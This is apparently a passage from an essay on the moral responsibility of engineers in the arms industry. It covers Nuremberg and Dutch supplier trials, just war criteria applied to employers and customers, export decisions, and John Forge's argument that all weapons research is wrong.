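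An American tribunal at Nuremberg did rule on the same charges against his son Alfried and other executives of the firm, and it acquitted them before the defence presented its case. In *United States v Krupp* (1948), the judges held that rearming Germany was not a crime in itself. The prosecution had to prove that the executives did it as part of the Nazi plans for aggressive war, and the judges took the earlier trial of the Nazi leaders to require actual knowledge of the plans for at least one invasion. That trial had also acquitted Albert Speer, who ran German arms production from 1942, of waging aggressive war, and the judges reasoned that if he was not guilty, the managers of one firm could not be. The Nuernberg Military Tribunal (1948) sentenced Alfried Krupp to twelve years on the remaining charges of looting and forced labour. Fichtelberg is still right that civilians have no immunity,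 because the judges expressly left open convicting industrialists of aggressive war, though they required much more than making weapons.

The trial of executives from the chemical company IG Farben ended similarly. TU Freiberg's *The Corporation on Trial* recounts that the judges convicted thirteen of them over forced labour and looting but acquitted every defendant of waging aggressive war. They held that this was a crime only for those who planned the war or led the country into it. If they convicted followers too, they saw no principled way to avoid convicting private soldiers, farmers who grew more food and housewives who saved fat for munitions. This is the responsibility dilemma that Lazar raises against revisionist just war theory, and the judges avoided it by setting a very high standard for guilt.

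The judges also acquitted the executives over Zyklon B, the insecticide that the SS used to murder prisoners at Auschwitz. IG Farben owned 42.5% of the company that sold it, and three of the accused sat on that company's board. But the board seldom met, and the company's manager testified that he had told none of them what an SS man had revealed to him under threat of death. The judges did not think that large deliveries to the camps proved that the executives knew of the murders, because crowded camps also needed the chemical to kill insects.

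Bruno Tesch also sold Zyklon B. In *Statement at the trial of Bruno Tesch*, he swore that his firm had the sole right to supply it east of the Elbe, a region that included Auschwitz. In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried him, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and his senior technician Joachim Drosihn for supplying the gas "well knowing" that the SS would use it to kill people. *The Zyklon B Case* lists three facts the court had to be sure of: that the SS had gassed Allied nationals with Zyklon B, that Tesch's firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew what it was for. The prosecution did not have to prove that the accused wanted anyone to die.

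Tesch denied knowing that Zyklon B was being used to kill people. A former stenographer testified that he had told her in 1942, apparently horrified, that it was being used on human beings. A former bookkeeper had seen a report in which Tesch offered to train SS men to use it this way. There was no such direct evidence against Weinbacher, but he ran the firm while Tesch travelled, up to 200 days a year, and the prosecution argued that he must have noticed how much gas was going to Auschwitz. The court convicted both men, and they were hanged.

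Their lawyers made two arguments that weapons makers still use. Tesch's counsel said that supplying a material with legitimate uses was not a war crime, even if the supplier knew it was also being used to kill people. Weinbacher's counsel added that killing half a million people took very little gas compared with killing lice. If that was true, Zyklon B was primarily an insecticide even at Auschwitz, and Fichtelberg's qualifier "primarily" might have exempted both men from liability. After the verdict, Tesch's counsel pleaded that the SS would have found another way without him, but the court still sentenced him to death.

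Drosihn, the technician, was acquitted. The lawyer advising the court had asked whether there was any evidence that Drosihn could influence or prevent the deliveries, and said that if he could not, knowing what the gas was for could not make him guilty. Many engineers, like Drosihn, do technical work and have no say over sales. The rule is sensible for a court that can impose the death penalty, but it is too lenient as a moral standard, because an engineer who cannot stop a delivery can still stop working on the product.

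Sixty years later, the Dutch courts convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for Iraq's mustard-gas attacks on Iranians and on its own Kurdish population. The International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat* summarizes the appeal court's reasoning. The court found he knew that his chemical went into mustard gas, that Iraq was at war and had already used such gas, and that in the ordinary course of events it would do so again. He did not need to know about any particular attack or share Iraq's aims to be guilty, and the judges assumed that he acted only for money. According to JURIST's *Netherlands high court upholds conviction of Saddam chemical weapons supplier* (2009), the Supreme Court thought he showed intent by remaining Iraq's sole supplier after the gas attack on the town of Halabja, which killed about 5,000 people. His final sentence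 was sixteen and a half years.

Both lower courts acquitted him of complicity in genocide. Opinio Juris' *Dutch Court Concludes Anfal Campaign Wasn’t Genocide* (2007) explains that international law requires an accomplice to know of the plan to destroy a people, but not to share that aim. Dutch law requires only that the accomplice knowingly accepted a reasonable chance of genocide, and the appeal court thought the evidence did not prove even that. The same deliveries therefore made him an accomplice to the gassings as war crimes, but not as genocide.

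The courts also rejected the argument that a supplier is not responsible if someone else could have taken his place. Dawn's *Dutchman jailed for selling chemicals to Iraq* quotes the presiding judge at the first trial as saying that van Anraat could not argue that the attacks "would have happened even without his contribution". On appeal, the judges held that help only has to make the crime easier, not be indispensable, though they also found that his supplies were essential.

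Tesch, Weinbacher and van Anraat were convicted because they knew roughly how their customers were using the product. The Krupp and Farben executives were cleared of aggressive war partly because Hitler kept his plans secret from nearly everyone. A supplier can more easily learn that a customer is gassing civilians than that it is planning an invasion, so suppliers are easier to convict of crimes committed in war than of the crime of starting one. An engineer choosing a job does not need the proof a criminal court requires, and can act on a strong suspicion of either crime. Fichtelberg left open whether engineers must find out how their products are used. The Dutch appeal court came close to answering that question for traders in weapons and their raw materials when it warned that without "increased vigilance" they could become involved in the most serious crimes.

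## Judging an employer and its customers by the criteria for going to war

A government applies the ad bellum criteria to a particular war, but an engineer looking for a job can judge only an employer, its customers and their past behaviour, and so has to reword the criteria first. Fichtelberg suggests asking whether the company's work makes conflict more likely and whether it sells to governments that commit aggression. He thinks engineers are responsible for just cause only "in a very weak sense", through their choice of employer. His questions are a reasonable start, but they don't distinguish between several of the criteria.

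### The criteria as questions

To apply the criterion of just cause, an engineer can look up who buys the firm's weapons, which wars those governments have fought in the past thirty years, and how many of those wars responded to an attack or stopped a massacre. This record can be misleading, though. In 1955 no country had a worse record than Germany, yet an engineer in Munich who worked for the new West German army was helping to deter a Soviet invasion.

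Right intention applies to the firm as well as to the customer. Like other businesses, arms companies can seek profit without doing anything wrong. Profit becomes a problem when it sustains a programme for a weapon that nobody needs. Fichtelberg's examples include the Crusader howitzer, though he does not call the industry's conduct immoral in itself. Need is also hard for an engineer to judge. When the Pentagon's civilian leaders cancelled the Crusader in 2002, many people in the army objected, as did the manufacturer. An unneeded howitzer mostly wastes public money, which breaks none of the conditions for going to war. The engineer should worry more if the firm exaggerates a threat to justify the weapon, or looks for another buyer with a worse use for it.

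To apply the criterion of last resort, an engineer can consider whether the product will make it easier for a government to skip the alternatives to war. Pfaff (2020), in *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies*, raises this worry about any technology that distances soldiers from the violence they do. Such technology lowers the political risk of using force, so leaders may be tempted to pass over a more burdensome peaceful option. Leaders have a duty to try diplomacy first whatever weapons they own, but an engineer who knows that a particular government gives in to this temptation still has a reason not to add to it. The reason is not always decisive, since hardly anyone thinks it wrong to make body armour, which also makes fighting less risky.

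Prospect of success works differently, because a good weapon improves the prospects of whoever owns it. In February 2022 many Western officials expected Kyiv to fall within days, and shoulder-fired anti-tank missiles helped prevent that. The same missiles would have improved an invader's chances too, so an engineer can use this criterion only after settling the question of just cause. In *Jus Ante Bellum*, Wertheimer reports the lawyer Steven Haines's argument that if a state may fight only with a reasonable prospect of success, it has a duty to prepare well enough to have one. Wertheimer objects that a state's prospects depend on how strong its enemies are, so this duty would commit every country to a permanent arms race.

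### Eisenhower's warning

Fichtelberg's main argument about the causes of war comes from Dwight Eisenhower's farewell address as president in January 1961. Eisenhower, a former general, warned of the "unwarranted influence" of a military-industrial complex, by which he meant the armed forces together with the large permanent arms industry that supplied them. The argument has roughly four steps:

1. Before the Second World War, most of industry did well in peacetime and had little to gain from war, but a permanent arms industry does gain from it.
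2. The industry is big enough to push the government towards using what it makes, whether or not anyone intends this.
3. Large stockpiles also make leaders feel invincible, so they turn to war for problems they could have solved in other ways.
4. Engineers choose to work in this industry, so they bear some responsibility for its effects, as an engineer who designs machinery for a cigarette factory does for the effects of smoking.

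The first step is only partly true, because arms firms also profit from fear. During the Cold War, American companies earned billions from nuclear missiles that the government hoped never to fire. The second is hard to prove. Lobbying for contracts is easy to document, but it is much harder to name a war that the United States fought because an arms company wanted it. Eisenhower himself called the military establishment vital to keeping the peace. The comparison with cigarettes is also a little unfair, because countries sometimes need weapons to stop an invasion.

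Still, an engineer who applies the argument can check whether a firm lobbies only for contracts or also for the confrontations that would lead to them. American companies have to disclose much of their lobbying, so outsiders can find this out at least in part.

Fichtelberg applies the third step even to purely defensive technology, since a well-defended government may attack an enemy it would otherwise fear. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences, partly because a side that could stop most incoming missiles might be tempted to strike first. But defences can also prevent a war from growing. In November 2012 Israel's Iron Dome system shot down hundreds of rockets from Gaza, and the government agreed to a ceasefire without launching the ground invasion for which it had called up reservists. More Israeli deaths would have put it under greater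 pressure to invade. A designer of defensive equipment therefore has to ask what the customer would do if it had less to fear.

Regan and Davidovic argue in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* (2023) that a state developing AI weapons also has to consider how other states perceive the work. The reason, which Davidovic and Regan give in *Jus Ante Bellum and AI-enabled Weapons*, is that frightened rivals may field such weapons of their own without rigorous testing or legal review.

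### The excuse that soldiers have

Fichtelberg himself states the obvious reply that engineers could make to all this. Many just war theorists hold that ordinary soldiers are not to blame for an unjust war, because their leaders started it. He quotes Rousseau, who saw war as a relation between states in which individuals are enemies only by accident. Nobody consults soldiers or engineers about going to war, and engineers are even further from the decision, so if soldiers are not to blame, it seems that engineers cannot be either.

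Fichtelberg answers by appealing to the military-industrial complex, but there are better answers. McMahan and other revisionists reject the premise about soldiers. They think soldiers who fight in an unjust war have at most an excuse, such as the threat of prison or lies from their government. An excuse covers only the person who has it. A conscript who fires a missile because he will go to prison otherwise may be blameless, but his excuse does not cover the engineer who designed the missile for a good salary.

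Someone who agrees with Walzer about soldiers can accept the premise and still reject the conclusion. Walzer excuses soldiers partly because of their servitude, and their distance from the decision has little to do with it. Engineers are further from it but much freer. Arms companies do not conscript them, and they can usually leave after giving notice, whereas even a volunteer soldier who walks away from a war is a deserter. Wertheimer adds that armies train people to obey, and that it is widely accepted that soldiers can knowingly contribute to a serious wrong without being unprofessional. He thinks civilian professions have no comparable tendency to make disobedience unthinkable.

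Some engineers cannot easily quit. When Russia called up reservists in September 2022, it let workers in the arms industry defer their service, so an engineer who quit a missile plant risked being sent to the front. That engineer's excuse for staying is nearly as good as a conscript's excuse for fighting. An American engineer with a mortgage and skills that only arms companies want has a weaker excuse, and an engineer with three other job offers has none.

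Engineers who help with an unjust war usually deserve less blame than the ministers who started it, because they contributed less and knew less. But this does not support the objection's claim that their distance from the war frees them from all blame.

### Weapons that come before the war

A more awkward problem is that engineers usually have to decide whether to work on a weapon years before there is a war to judge, and the weapon may outlast the government that bought it. In the 1970s the American company Grumman delivered 79 F-14 fighters to the Shah of Iran, then an American ally. Nobody at Grumman could have predicted that after the 1979 revolution the planes would belong to a government that regarded the United States as its chief enemy, or that by the end of 1980 it would be using them to defend Iran against an Iraqi invasion.

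Before a war begins, an engineer can judge how a country is preparing for war, though not the war's cause. Some philosophers call the standards for just preparation *jus ante bellum*. Harry van der Linden proposes six principles in *Just Military Preparedness (Jus ante Bellum)* (2010). According to Wertheimer, the first requires a country to organize its forces only for a just cause, which for van der Linden means protecting people against massive violations of their rights by large-scale armed violence. The fifth requires it to balance security against other values, such as health and education. The sixth has a competent authority with right intention decide whether the country complies with the other five.

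Van der Linden concludes that the United States satisfies none of the six. In *Barack Obama, Resort to Force, and U.S. Military Hegemony*, van der Linden (2009) had already used an earlier list of five to predict that the new administration would fight unjust wars because it meant to keep the country's military dominance. If this reasoning is sound, an engineer can judge a customer in peacetime by the forces it maintains. A country that buys aircraft carriers and landing ships is planning to do more than guard its borders. However, American carriers also helped to free Kuwait in 1991, and a country that cannot send forces abroad cannot rescue anyone there from a massacre. It is also hard to say whether the prediction came true. The Obama administration bombed Libya in 2011 to protect civilians, with the UN Security Council's authorization, and people still disagree about whether that war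 was just.

Wertheimer objects that no international court could apply the first or the fifth principle, and that each nation must decide for itself how much security is worth. This is a good reason to keep the principles out of international law, but it matters little to an engineer choosing a job, who does not have to convict anyone. Existing law is not much help to the engineer either, because a contract can be legal and still help a government prepare for aggression. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, finds glaring inadequacies in how the UN Charter, international humanitarian law and international criminal law regulate peacetime military preparations.

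Pfaff, a research professor at the US Army War College, writes mainly for the people who decide which technologies armed forces acquire. He focuses on disruptive technologies, which change how opponents compete, as the submarine did. In his view, a state may develop one if it passes three tests: its effects must be consistent with the rules of war and with what the state owes its own soldiers and citizens, it must be necessary, and it must not be disproportionate.

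Pfaff uses the test of necessity to address the timing problem. Walzer allows a state facing imminent and catastrophic defeat to set aside the in bello rules, but Pfaff points out that the threat is not yet imminent when people decide to develop a weapon. He therefore proposes that the technology must be needed to prevent a disadvantage that an adversary would probably exploit, not merely to provide an advantage. The state should also prefer a less efficient option that breaks no norms, if it is enough to offset the adversary. An air force that wants to give its pilots amphetamines so that they can fly more missions should first consider training more crews or moving its bases closer to the targets.

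Pfaff takes his threshold from Einstein, who supported building the atomic bomb because Germany might build one first. The example also shows how the threshold can mislead, since Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. Both sides in an arms race can sincerely believe they are avoiding a disadvantage. The threshold works better if people keep checking whether the danger is still there. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb. When he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up, he left, but hardly any of his colleagues did.

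Pfaff adds eight measures. Some are for generals to carry out, such as rotating soldiers between safer and more dangerous posts, but engineers can act on others. He wants measures against proliferation in place from the start of research, and tests of how a technology affects its operators in every expected use. He would permit work on weapons that violate the rules of war only to get them banned or to deter their spread and use, and only alongside efforts to ban or restrict them. An engineer considering a job could ask who is responsible for each of these measures, and should be wary if nobody is.

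### The war with Iran

By early March 2026 the United States and Israel were at war with Iran, and American officials and churchmen were soon debating it in terms of just war theory. Cardinal Robert McElroy, the archbishop of Washington, judged that the war failed at least three of the theory's criteria. According to the National Catholic Reporter (2026), he found no just cause because there was no objectively verifiable Iranian attack, under way or imminent, and he warned that accepting preventive war would jeopardize every limit on going to war. He found no right intention because the government's aims were unclear. In a homily on 11 April, reproduced in *Cardinal McElroy's call for action*, he said these aims had ranged from unconditional surrender to regime change to removing nuclear materials. He also said that the government had not pursued negotiation to its end.

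The Washington Examiner's *Attacks by Trump and Vance fuel debate over 'Just War' doctrine* reports that Vice President JD Vance replied by citing the theory's long history and the American soldiers who liberated France. The liberation of France shows that some wars are just, but not that this one was. House Speaker Mike Johnson had a better argument. He suggested that Trump and Vance understood from classified briefings how high the stakes were (Egypt Independent, 2026). Pope Leo was not persuaded, and *Pope Leo says war with Iran is not a 'just war'* (Giangrave, 2026) reports that he told journalists in June that "there is no just war there".

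If Johnson was right, the ad bellum criteria gave an engineer who was already supplying the American forces no reason to stop when the war began. But most engineers could not see the briefings, and in 2003 another administration had relied on secret intelligence about Iraqi weapons that did not exist. McElroy's standard goes too far the other way, because a government cannot let outsiders verify evidence it has to keep secret. A state with a spy in the enemy's headquarters might know of a real attack that it cannot prove. It seems reasonable to give a government some benefit of the doubt, though less when its stated aims keep changing.

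If McElroy was right, what the engineer should have done depended on the work. Someone updating targeting software for the air strikes was helping an unjust war from week to week, and should have asked for other work or resigned. The Catholic Herald's *Cardinal McElroy says conflict with Iran is morally illegitimate* (2026) reports that he condemned continuing the war as well as starting it, so the engineer could not justify staying by arguing that the war had already started and somebody had to finish it. Someone making interceptors to protect people in the Gulf states from Iranian missiles had a better case for carrying on, because those people had done nothing to lose their right not to be attacked, though the interceptors also made it easier for the United States to keep fighting. An engineer designing a submarine for the 2030s was contributing nothing to this war, but could consider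 it alongside the liberation of Kuwait and the invasion of Iraq when judging the customer.

How much McElroy's findings prove depends on which version of just war theory one accepts. According to Religion News Service (2026), a war must meet all six criteria, so failing any one makes it unjust. An engineer who agrees with Lazar that only last resort and proportionality are strictly necessary would give more weight to McElroy's remark about negotiation than to his finding about intention, and would ask whether further talks had a decent chance of working. The unclear aims would still be a bad sign, because nobody can estimate a war's prospect of success without knowing what would count as success.

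### Selling abroad

Engineers whose firm supplies only their own government know who the customer is, while an exporter's engineers work for any customer the sales department finds and the government licenses. Fichtelberg avoids the usual term "defense industry" partly because foreign buyers do not use all their weapons for defence. He holds that a firm selling powerful weapons to unstable and aggressive states shares responsibility for what those states do.

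In 1970 Argentina ordered two destroyers of a new British design, one from a British shipyard and one to be built in Argentina. A military junta seized power in 1976, before the Argentine-built ship was finished. In April 1982 that ship, the *Santísima Trinidad*, carried commandos for the invasion of the Falkland Islands, a British territory. A British engineer could hardly have foreseen this in 1970. But by the end of 1978 the junta had murdered thousands of its own citizens and nearly gone to war with Chile over other islands, so anyone still working on parts for the ship had good reason to stop.

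Exporting only defensive weapons does not solve the problem, as the Falklands War shows. France had sold Argentina Exocet anti-ship missiles, which are useful for defending a coast. Argentina used them to hold on to islands it had just seized, and one sank the destroyer HMS *Sheffield* and killed twenty of its crew. Ukraine has needed tanks, which are usually considered offensive weapons, to take back its own land.

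Exports to a country already under attack are easier to judge, because the engineer can assess the cause of an actual war. Anyone making anti-tank missiles for Ukraine in 2022 knew that Russia had invaded it. Fabre (2024), in *Military Intervention in Interstate Armed Conflicts*, notes that international lawyers think it obvious that other countries may themselves use force to help a victim of aggression, while just war theorists are less sure. Sending weapons is normally a smaller step than sending troops, so a good argument for intervening would usually justify sending weapons too. However, the weapons may later be used outside the war they were made for. The United States gave Stinger anti-aircraft missiles to Afghan fighters resisting the Soviet Union in the 1980s, and the CIA spent much of the next decade trying to buy them back.

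Governments sometimes cut off a customer, but usually too late. Turkey used American weapons when it invaded Cyprus in 1974. Congress imposed an arms embargo in 1975 and lifted it in 1978, with Turkish troops still on the island. Engineers cannot take back what they have built, but they can refuse to work on upgrades and spare parts. Modern aircraft are hard to keep flying without that support. Iran has had to strip some of its F-14s for parts to keep the others flying.

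## Proportionality and the case against all weapons research

The philosopher John Forge concludes that all weapons research is wrong. By weapons research he means designing new or improved weapons and the systems that support them, not producing weapons that already exist. His reason is that nobody can withhold a design once other people have copied it, whereas an exporter can ground a customer's fighters by withholding spare parts. If he is right, designers have no need to investigate their customers, because the research is wrong whoever the customer is.

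### From harming people to designing weapons

Forge has developed his argument in books and articles since 2004. The version he defends against the military ethicist Jai Galliott in *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Galliott and Forge 2021) runs roughly like this:

1. It is wrong to harm people without good reason to believe that this will prevent at least as much harm.
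2. So it is also wrong to provide new means of harming people without good reason to believe that this will prevent at least as much harm.
3. Weapons research provides new means of harming people, in the form of designs.
4. Other people can copy a design anywhere, for decades, so its designer cannot know or guess all the ways they will use it.
5. So no designer can have good reason to believe that a design will prevent at least as much harm as it causes.
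6. So weapons research is always wrong.

In *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* (2007), Forge imagines a weapons researcher called J who protests that she harms nobody, since she only does calculations in a laboratory where not even an animal gets hurt. Forge answers that if harming people needs a justification, so does knowingly giving others the means to do it, and J can hardly claim not to know what a weapons laboratory produces. This seems right, since someone who knowingly hands a shooter the gun shares the blame for the shooting.

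The argument depends heavily on the difference between a weapon and its design. A design can outlast the weapons made from it, the designer and the state that ordered it. Hobbyists still build the onager, a catapult that Forge says the defenders of Syracuse used in 212 BC. Mikhail Kalashnikov designed the AK-47 assault rifle for the Soviet army. At least ten countries have since made it, and its users have included the North Vietnamese army, Soviet troops in Afghanistan and al-Qaeda in Iraq. In 2006 Kalashnikov said he did not worry when people used his guns for national liberation, but it upset him to see peaceful people killed with them. He calmed himself by remembering that he had invented the gun "to protect the interests of my country".

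Other countries can also copy a weapon within a few years. Russia began launching Iranian Shahed-136 attack drones at Ukraine in 2022 and was soon building its own version. By the end of 2025 the United States had sent a copy to the Middle East, within range of Iran, an outcome the Iranian designers are very unlikely to have intended.

Forge does not object to producing weapons for a good cause. He thinks the Soviet factories that built T-34 tanks to fight Germany were justified. But in 1953 Soviet troops used T-34s to suppress an uprising in East Germany, and in 1956 they used them against the Hungarian revolution. For Forge, the problem is that these were different tanks built to the same design. A factory's managers produce a limited number of tanks for a war they can see, but every later factory can also use the designer's work.

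The example is awkward for Forge, because the factories could not have built T-34s if engineers had not designed them. Someone can consistently think that a weapon should never have existed and that, once it does, people may defend themselves with it. But if the Soviet engineers had followed Forge's advice and the German engineers had not, the Soviet army would have had to fight the whole war with the older, weaker tanks that made up most of its force in 1941.

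Forge also makes no exception for defensive or precise weapons. He thinks a mission can be defensive but no weapon is inherently so, and his main example is missile defence, which can make a first strike more tempting. On precision, he argues that if a bridge stands near a hospital, an attacker will prefer guided bombs whether the aim is to spare the hospital or to hit it. But an air force that wants to destroy the hospital can do it with many unguided bombs, whereas one that wants to destroy only the bridge needs precision, so guided bombs help the more scrupulous attacker more.

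### Why car designers are not guilty

Galliott objects that Forge's reasoning would condemn nearly all technology. Car designers cannot foresee every use of their cars, and cars kill people, yet governments regulate new cars rather than ban them. Forge reports that David Resnik made the same objection in a 2014 review of Forge's book *Designed to Kill*.

Forge answers by distinguishing three kinds of purpose an artefact can have. Its primary purpose is what it is designed to do. An assault rifle's primary purpose is to kill or otherwise harm people by shooting them. A derivative purpose depends on the primary one. For example, a guard can stop a fight by pointing a rifle, but only because rifles can kill. A secondary purpose is a use unrelated to the primary one, as when soldiers put a flower in the barrel to cheer up their barracks.

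Forge holds that designers are always responsible for the primary purpose of what they design, but not for every other use. If a terrorist drives a truck into a crowd, the truck's designer is not responsible, because the truck is for hauling goods. A rifle's designer does not have that excuse when somebody fires the rifle into a crowd. Forge argues in *Purposes and Means* that "the means to harm" is the canonical description of a weapon, so designers cannot avoid responsibility by describing it differently. Calling it a deterrent does not help, because a weapon deters only because it can do harm, and it can still do harm when there is nobody left to deter. After the Cold War, the United States rearmed cruise missiles that had helped to deter the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact and fired them in the Gulf wars.

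Forge has the stronger argument here. Galliott thinks it matters little that killing is one of a weapon's intended uses, but most people would think worse of an engineer who designed a truck for running people over, even if it killed no more people than an ordinary truck. Forge also calls weapons the only artefacts whose primary purpose is to kill, which is nearly true, since there are few exceptions besides mousetraps and the gallows.

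However, his answer makes the argument depend on what a thing is for as well as how much harm it does. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year, more than wars do in most years, yet Forge does not ask car designers to prove that cars prevent as many deaths. He would also have to excuse the designers of the Toyota pickups on which Chad's army mounted anti-tank missiles in 1987, when it drove Libyan troops out of the north of the country. Supporting systems raise the opposite difficulty, because Forge counts Robert Watson-Watt, who developed British radar in the 1930s, as a weapons researcher, although the primary purpose of radar is to find aircraft. To include radar, he has to consider the purpose of the whole air-defence system, not just the device.

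### How many bad uses are too many?

Most designs that stay in service for long will have both justified and unjustified uses. Suppose that each justified use prevents net harm *b*, meaning the harm it prevents minus the harm it does, and that each unjustified use does net harm *h*. If *p* is the share of uses that are justified, the average benefit per use is

*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *h*

The design breaks even when this is zero, which happens when

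*p* = *h* ÷ (*b* + *h*)

If an unjustified use of a weapon does as much harm as a justified use prevents, at least half of the uses have to be justified for the weapon not to do more harm than good. If an unjustified use does three times as much harm, at least three quarters have to be. Suppose armies use a new mortar in twenty campaigns, twelve of them justified. If on balance the mortar saves 1,000 lives in each justified campaign and causes 1,000 deaths in each unjustified one, it saves 4,000 lives overall. If it causes 3,000 deaths in each unjustified campaign, it causes 12,000 more deaths than it prevents, even though most of its uses were justified.

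At most one side in a war has a just cause, and sometimes neither does. So if both sides use a design equally, no more than half of its uses can be justified. The design then does at most as much good as harm when *b* and *h* are equal, and more harm than good when *h* is larger. Opposing sides quite often use the same design. In the Second World War, American warships fired 20-millimetre Oerlikon guns, a Swiss design, at Japanese Zero fighters whose cannon also came from an Oerlikon design.

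A design can do better than this if defenders use it more than aggressors do. Deterrence also counts, since a weapon that prevents an invasion without being fired has had a justified use. The harms and benefits must also be measured against what people would have done with older weapons. If soldiers would have carried out the same massacre with their old rifles, the new rifle adds nothing to *h*.

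The share of a weapon's uses that are justified does not show how often it will be used. *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies* points out that new technologies allow more kinds of actors to pursue their aims by military means. A cheap rifle may let a militia start a war it could not otherwise have fought. If too few of the rifle's uses are justified for its benefits to match its harms, each additional war of this kind increases the net harm.

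### Ignorance and the duty to prevent harm

Forge thinks nobody can estimate the share of justified uses in advance. In *Proportionality, just war theory and weapons innovation* (2009), he uses this to object to the ad bellum condition of proportionality itself. He argues that weapons innovation always adds to the harms of a war, and that nobody can determine these harms before the war begins, partly because it is unclear how far into the future to count. His examples are the Greek catapult, the AK-47 and the atomic bomb. He concludes that nobody can apply the condition to a war before it starts.

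This standard requires more knowledge than people usually have when they make moral decisions. In *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, Hurka grants that judgments of proportionality require "complex and controversial" assessments of the facts, but he tries to clarify the condition rather than abandon it. Designers can make rough estimates too. A torpedo for a navy that guards its secrets and has attacked nobody for a century will probably have a better record than a cheap, simple rifle for a government that often arms insurgents abroad. Kalashnikov could not have predicted al-Qaeda, but someone in his position might have guessed that the rifle would spread.

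Designers' inability to estimate the share does not by itself mean they should refuse, because good uses can be as hard to foresee as bad ones. When Soviet engineers were finishing the T-34 in the winter of 1939–40, their government had just invaded eastern Poland and was attacking Finland. Anyone who judged the government by its record would have refused the work. In June 1941 Germany invaded the Soviet Union, with plans to starve millions of its civilians, and the tank became one of the country's best defences.

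Forge's argument that ignorance justifies refusing weapons work also depends on his claim that failing to prevent harm is not blameworthy. If that is true, refusing is always the safe choice, because an engineer may have to answer for what a weapon does but not for refusing to design it, even if an army overruns the country. Galliott rejects this claim and argues that engineers sometimes have a duty to design weapons.

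Without some qualification, Forge's claim is hard to believe. Someone who watches a child drown in a shallow pond has done no harm, yet nearly everyone would blame them. It is more plausible that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Suppose that it is *k* times worse. The break-even share then becomes

*kh* ÷ (*b* + *kh*)

If *b* and *h* are equal and doing harm is twice as bad (*k* = 2), two thirds of the uses have to be justified. If it is nine times as bad (*k* = 9), the share rises to nine tenths, and it gets close to 100% only when *k* is enormous. Yet Forge insists on a guarantee of justified use, and objects that no designer can have good reason to expect *only* justified uses. His own principle requires only that a design prevent at least as much harm as it causes, and a design with a fair number of unjustified uses could still do that.

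### Designing weapons during a war

Forge used to allow exceptions. Forge (2004), in *The Morality of Weapons Research*, permitted the work if there was strong assurance that people would use the results only as a just means in a just cause. Three years later, he advised young scientists to do weapons research only when their country faced an immediate threat of aggression. He proposed that they form a collective, keep the patents, license them to state manufacturers until the threat had passed, and have any remaining weapons destroyed. He admitted that this might be utopian.

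In 1934 the physicist Leo Szilard applied for a patent on the nuclear chain reaction, and in 1936 he assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann still discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938, and a patent would not have stopped a government at war from using their discovery.

Forge himself raises a harder case. Suppose a nuclear power has branded J's state a pariah and may attack it. Building a bomb might deter the attack, but it might also keep in power a regime that later uses the bomb on its neighbours.

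Forge has since given up the wartime exception, partly because of what he calls the practical argument in *The Real Costs of War*. Weapons designers have to justify their work when they decide to do it, and they cannot know then whether the war will do more good than harm. If the war later turns out to have been worth fighting, that does not justify their earlier decision. Forge concedes that people can sometimes make decent estimates, but he thinks this is possible only for short wars in which a coalition has overwhelming force, and such a coalition has neither the need nor the time to design new weapons.

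The 1991 war over Kuwait is a partial counterexample. The American air force could not reach some of Iraq's deepest command bunkers, so within a few weeks engineers designed a new guided bomb, the GBU-28, and built the first ones out of old howitzer barrels. Forge is therefore wrong about how long such work takes, but he may still be right about the need for it, because aircraft dropped the first two bombs just before the ceasefire. The design also outlasted the emergency, and the United States later supplied the bomb to Israel.

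The First World War gives him better support. In *Science and War*, Bowler and Morus (2020) describe how scientists offered their services and worked on explosives and poison gas, though none of the new weapons was decisive. Germany first used mustard gas in 1917, and Iraq was still using it in the 1980s.

Forge's other argument against wartime research is about how governments behave. He thinks just war theory is the best account of the morality of war but doubts that states often consult it. He finds realism, the view that states go to war to serve their own interests, more plausible, though only as a description of what states do. If states care only about their interests, a designer who trusts a government because it is now fighting a just war has no assurance that it will not later use the same weapon for aggression.

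Realists may well be right that governments act from self-interest, but this does not make governments unpredictable, because interests can be easier to forecast than principles. Switzerland has not fought a foreign war since 1815, and someone who attributes this entirely to self-interest could still expect it to continue. Realism is a good reason to distrust what governments say about justice, and a stronger reason to worry about who else will get a weapon's design, as the Oerlikon guns show.

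### The atomic bomb

Forge became interested in weapons research because of the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs. Szilard pressed for the research because he feared that German physicists, who were among the best in the world, would build a bomb for Hitler. Given what he knew in 1942, he had about as good a reason to design a weapon as anyone has ever had. If Germany alone had possessed atomic bombs, tens of millions of people might have died, so even a modest chance of that outcome outweighed a good deal of later harm.

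The fear turned out to be mistaken. Forge writes that Germany never had a bomb programme. It did have a small research effort, but by 1942 the army no longer expected this to produce a weapon. Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project for this reason, later recalled General Leslie Groves, its director, remarking at a dinner in March 1944 that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat also recalled that some of those who stayed wanted to find out whether the bomb would work, and some hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan.

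In June 1945, James Franck chaired a committee of project scientists in Chicago that included Szilard. Their report urged the government to demonstrate the bomb on an uninhabited site before using it on people. Forge says that the government ignored the report, although Robert Oppenheimer and three other senior physicists did consider a demonstration and advised that none was likely to end the war. The scientists who had wanted a bomb as protection against Germany had no power to decide how it was used.

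In August the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. By the end of the year the bombs had killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people, most of them civilians. Destroying a city full of civilians violates the principle of discrimination even in a war with a just cause. Defenders of the bombings say the bombs saved more lives than they took by making an invasion of Japan unnecessary, and historians still argue about this. If the defenders are right, the bomb prevented more harm than it caused in 1945, but not for the reason that had persuaded Szilard.

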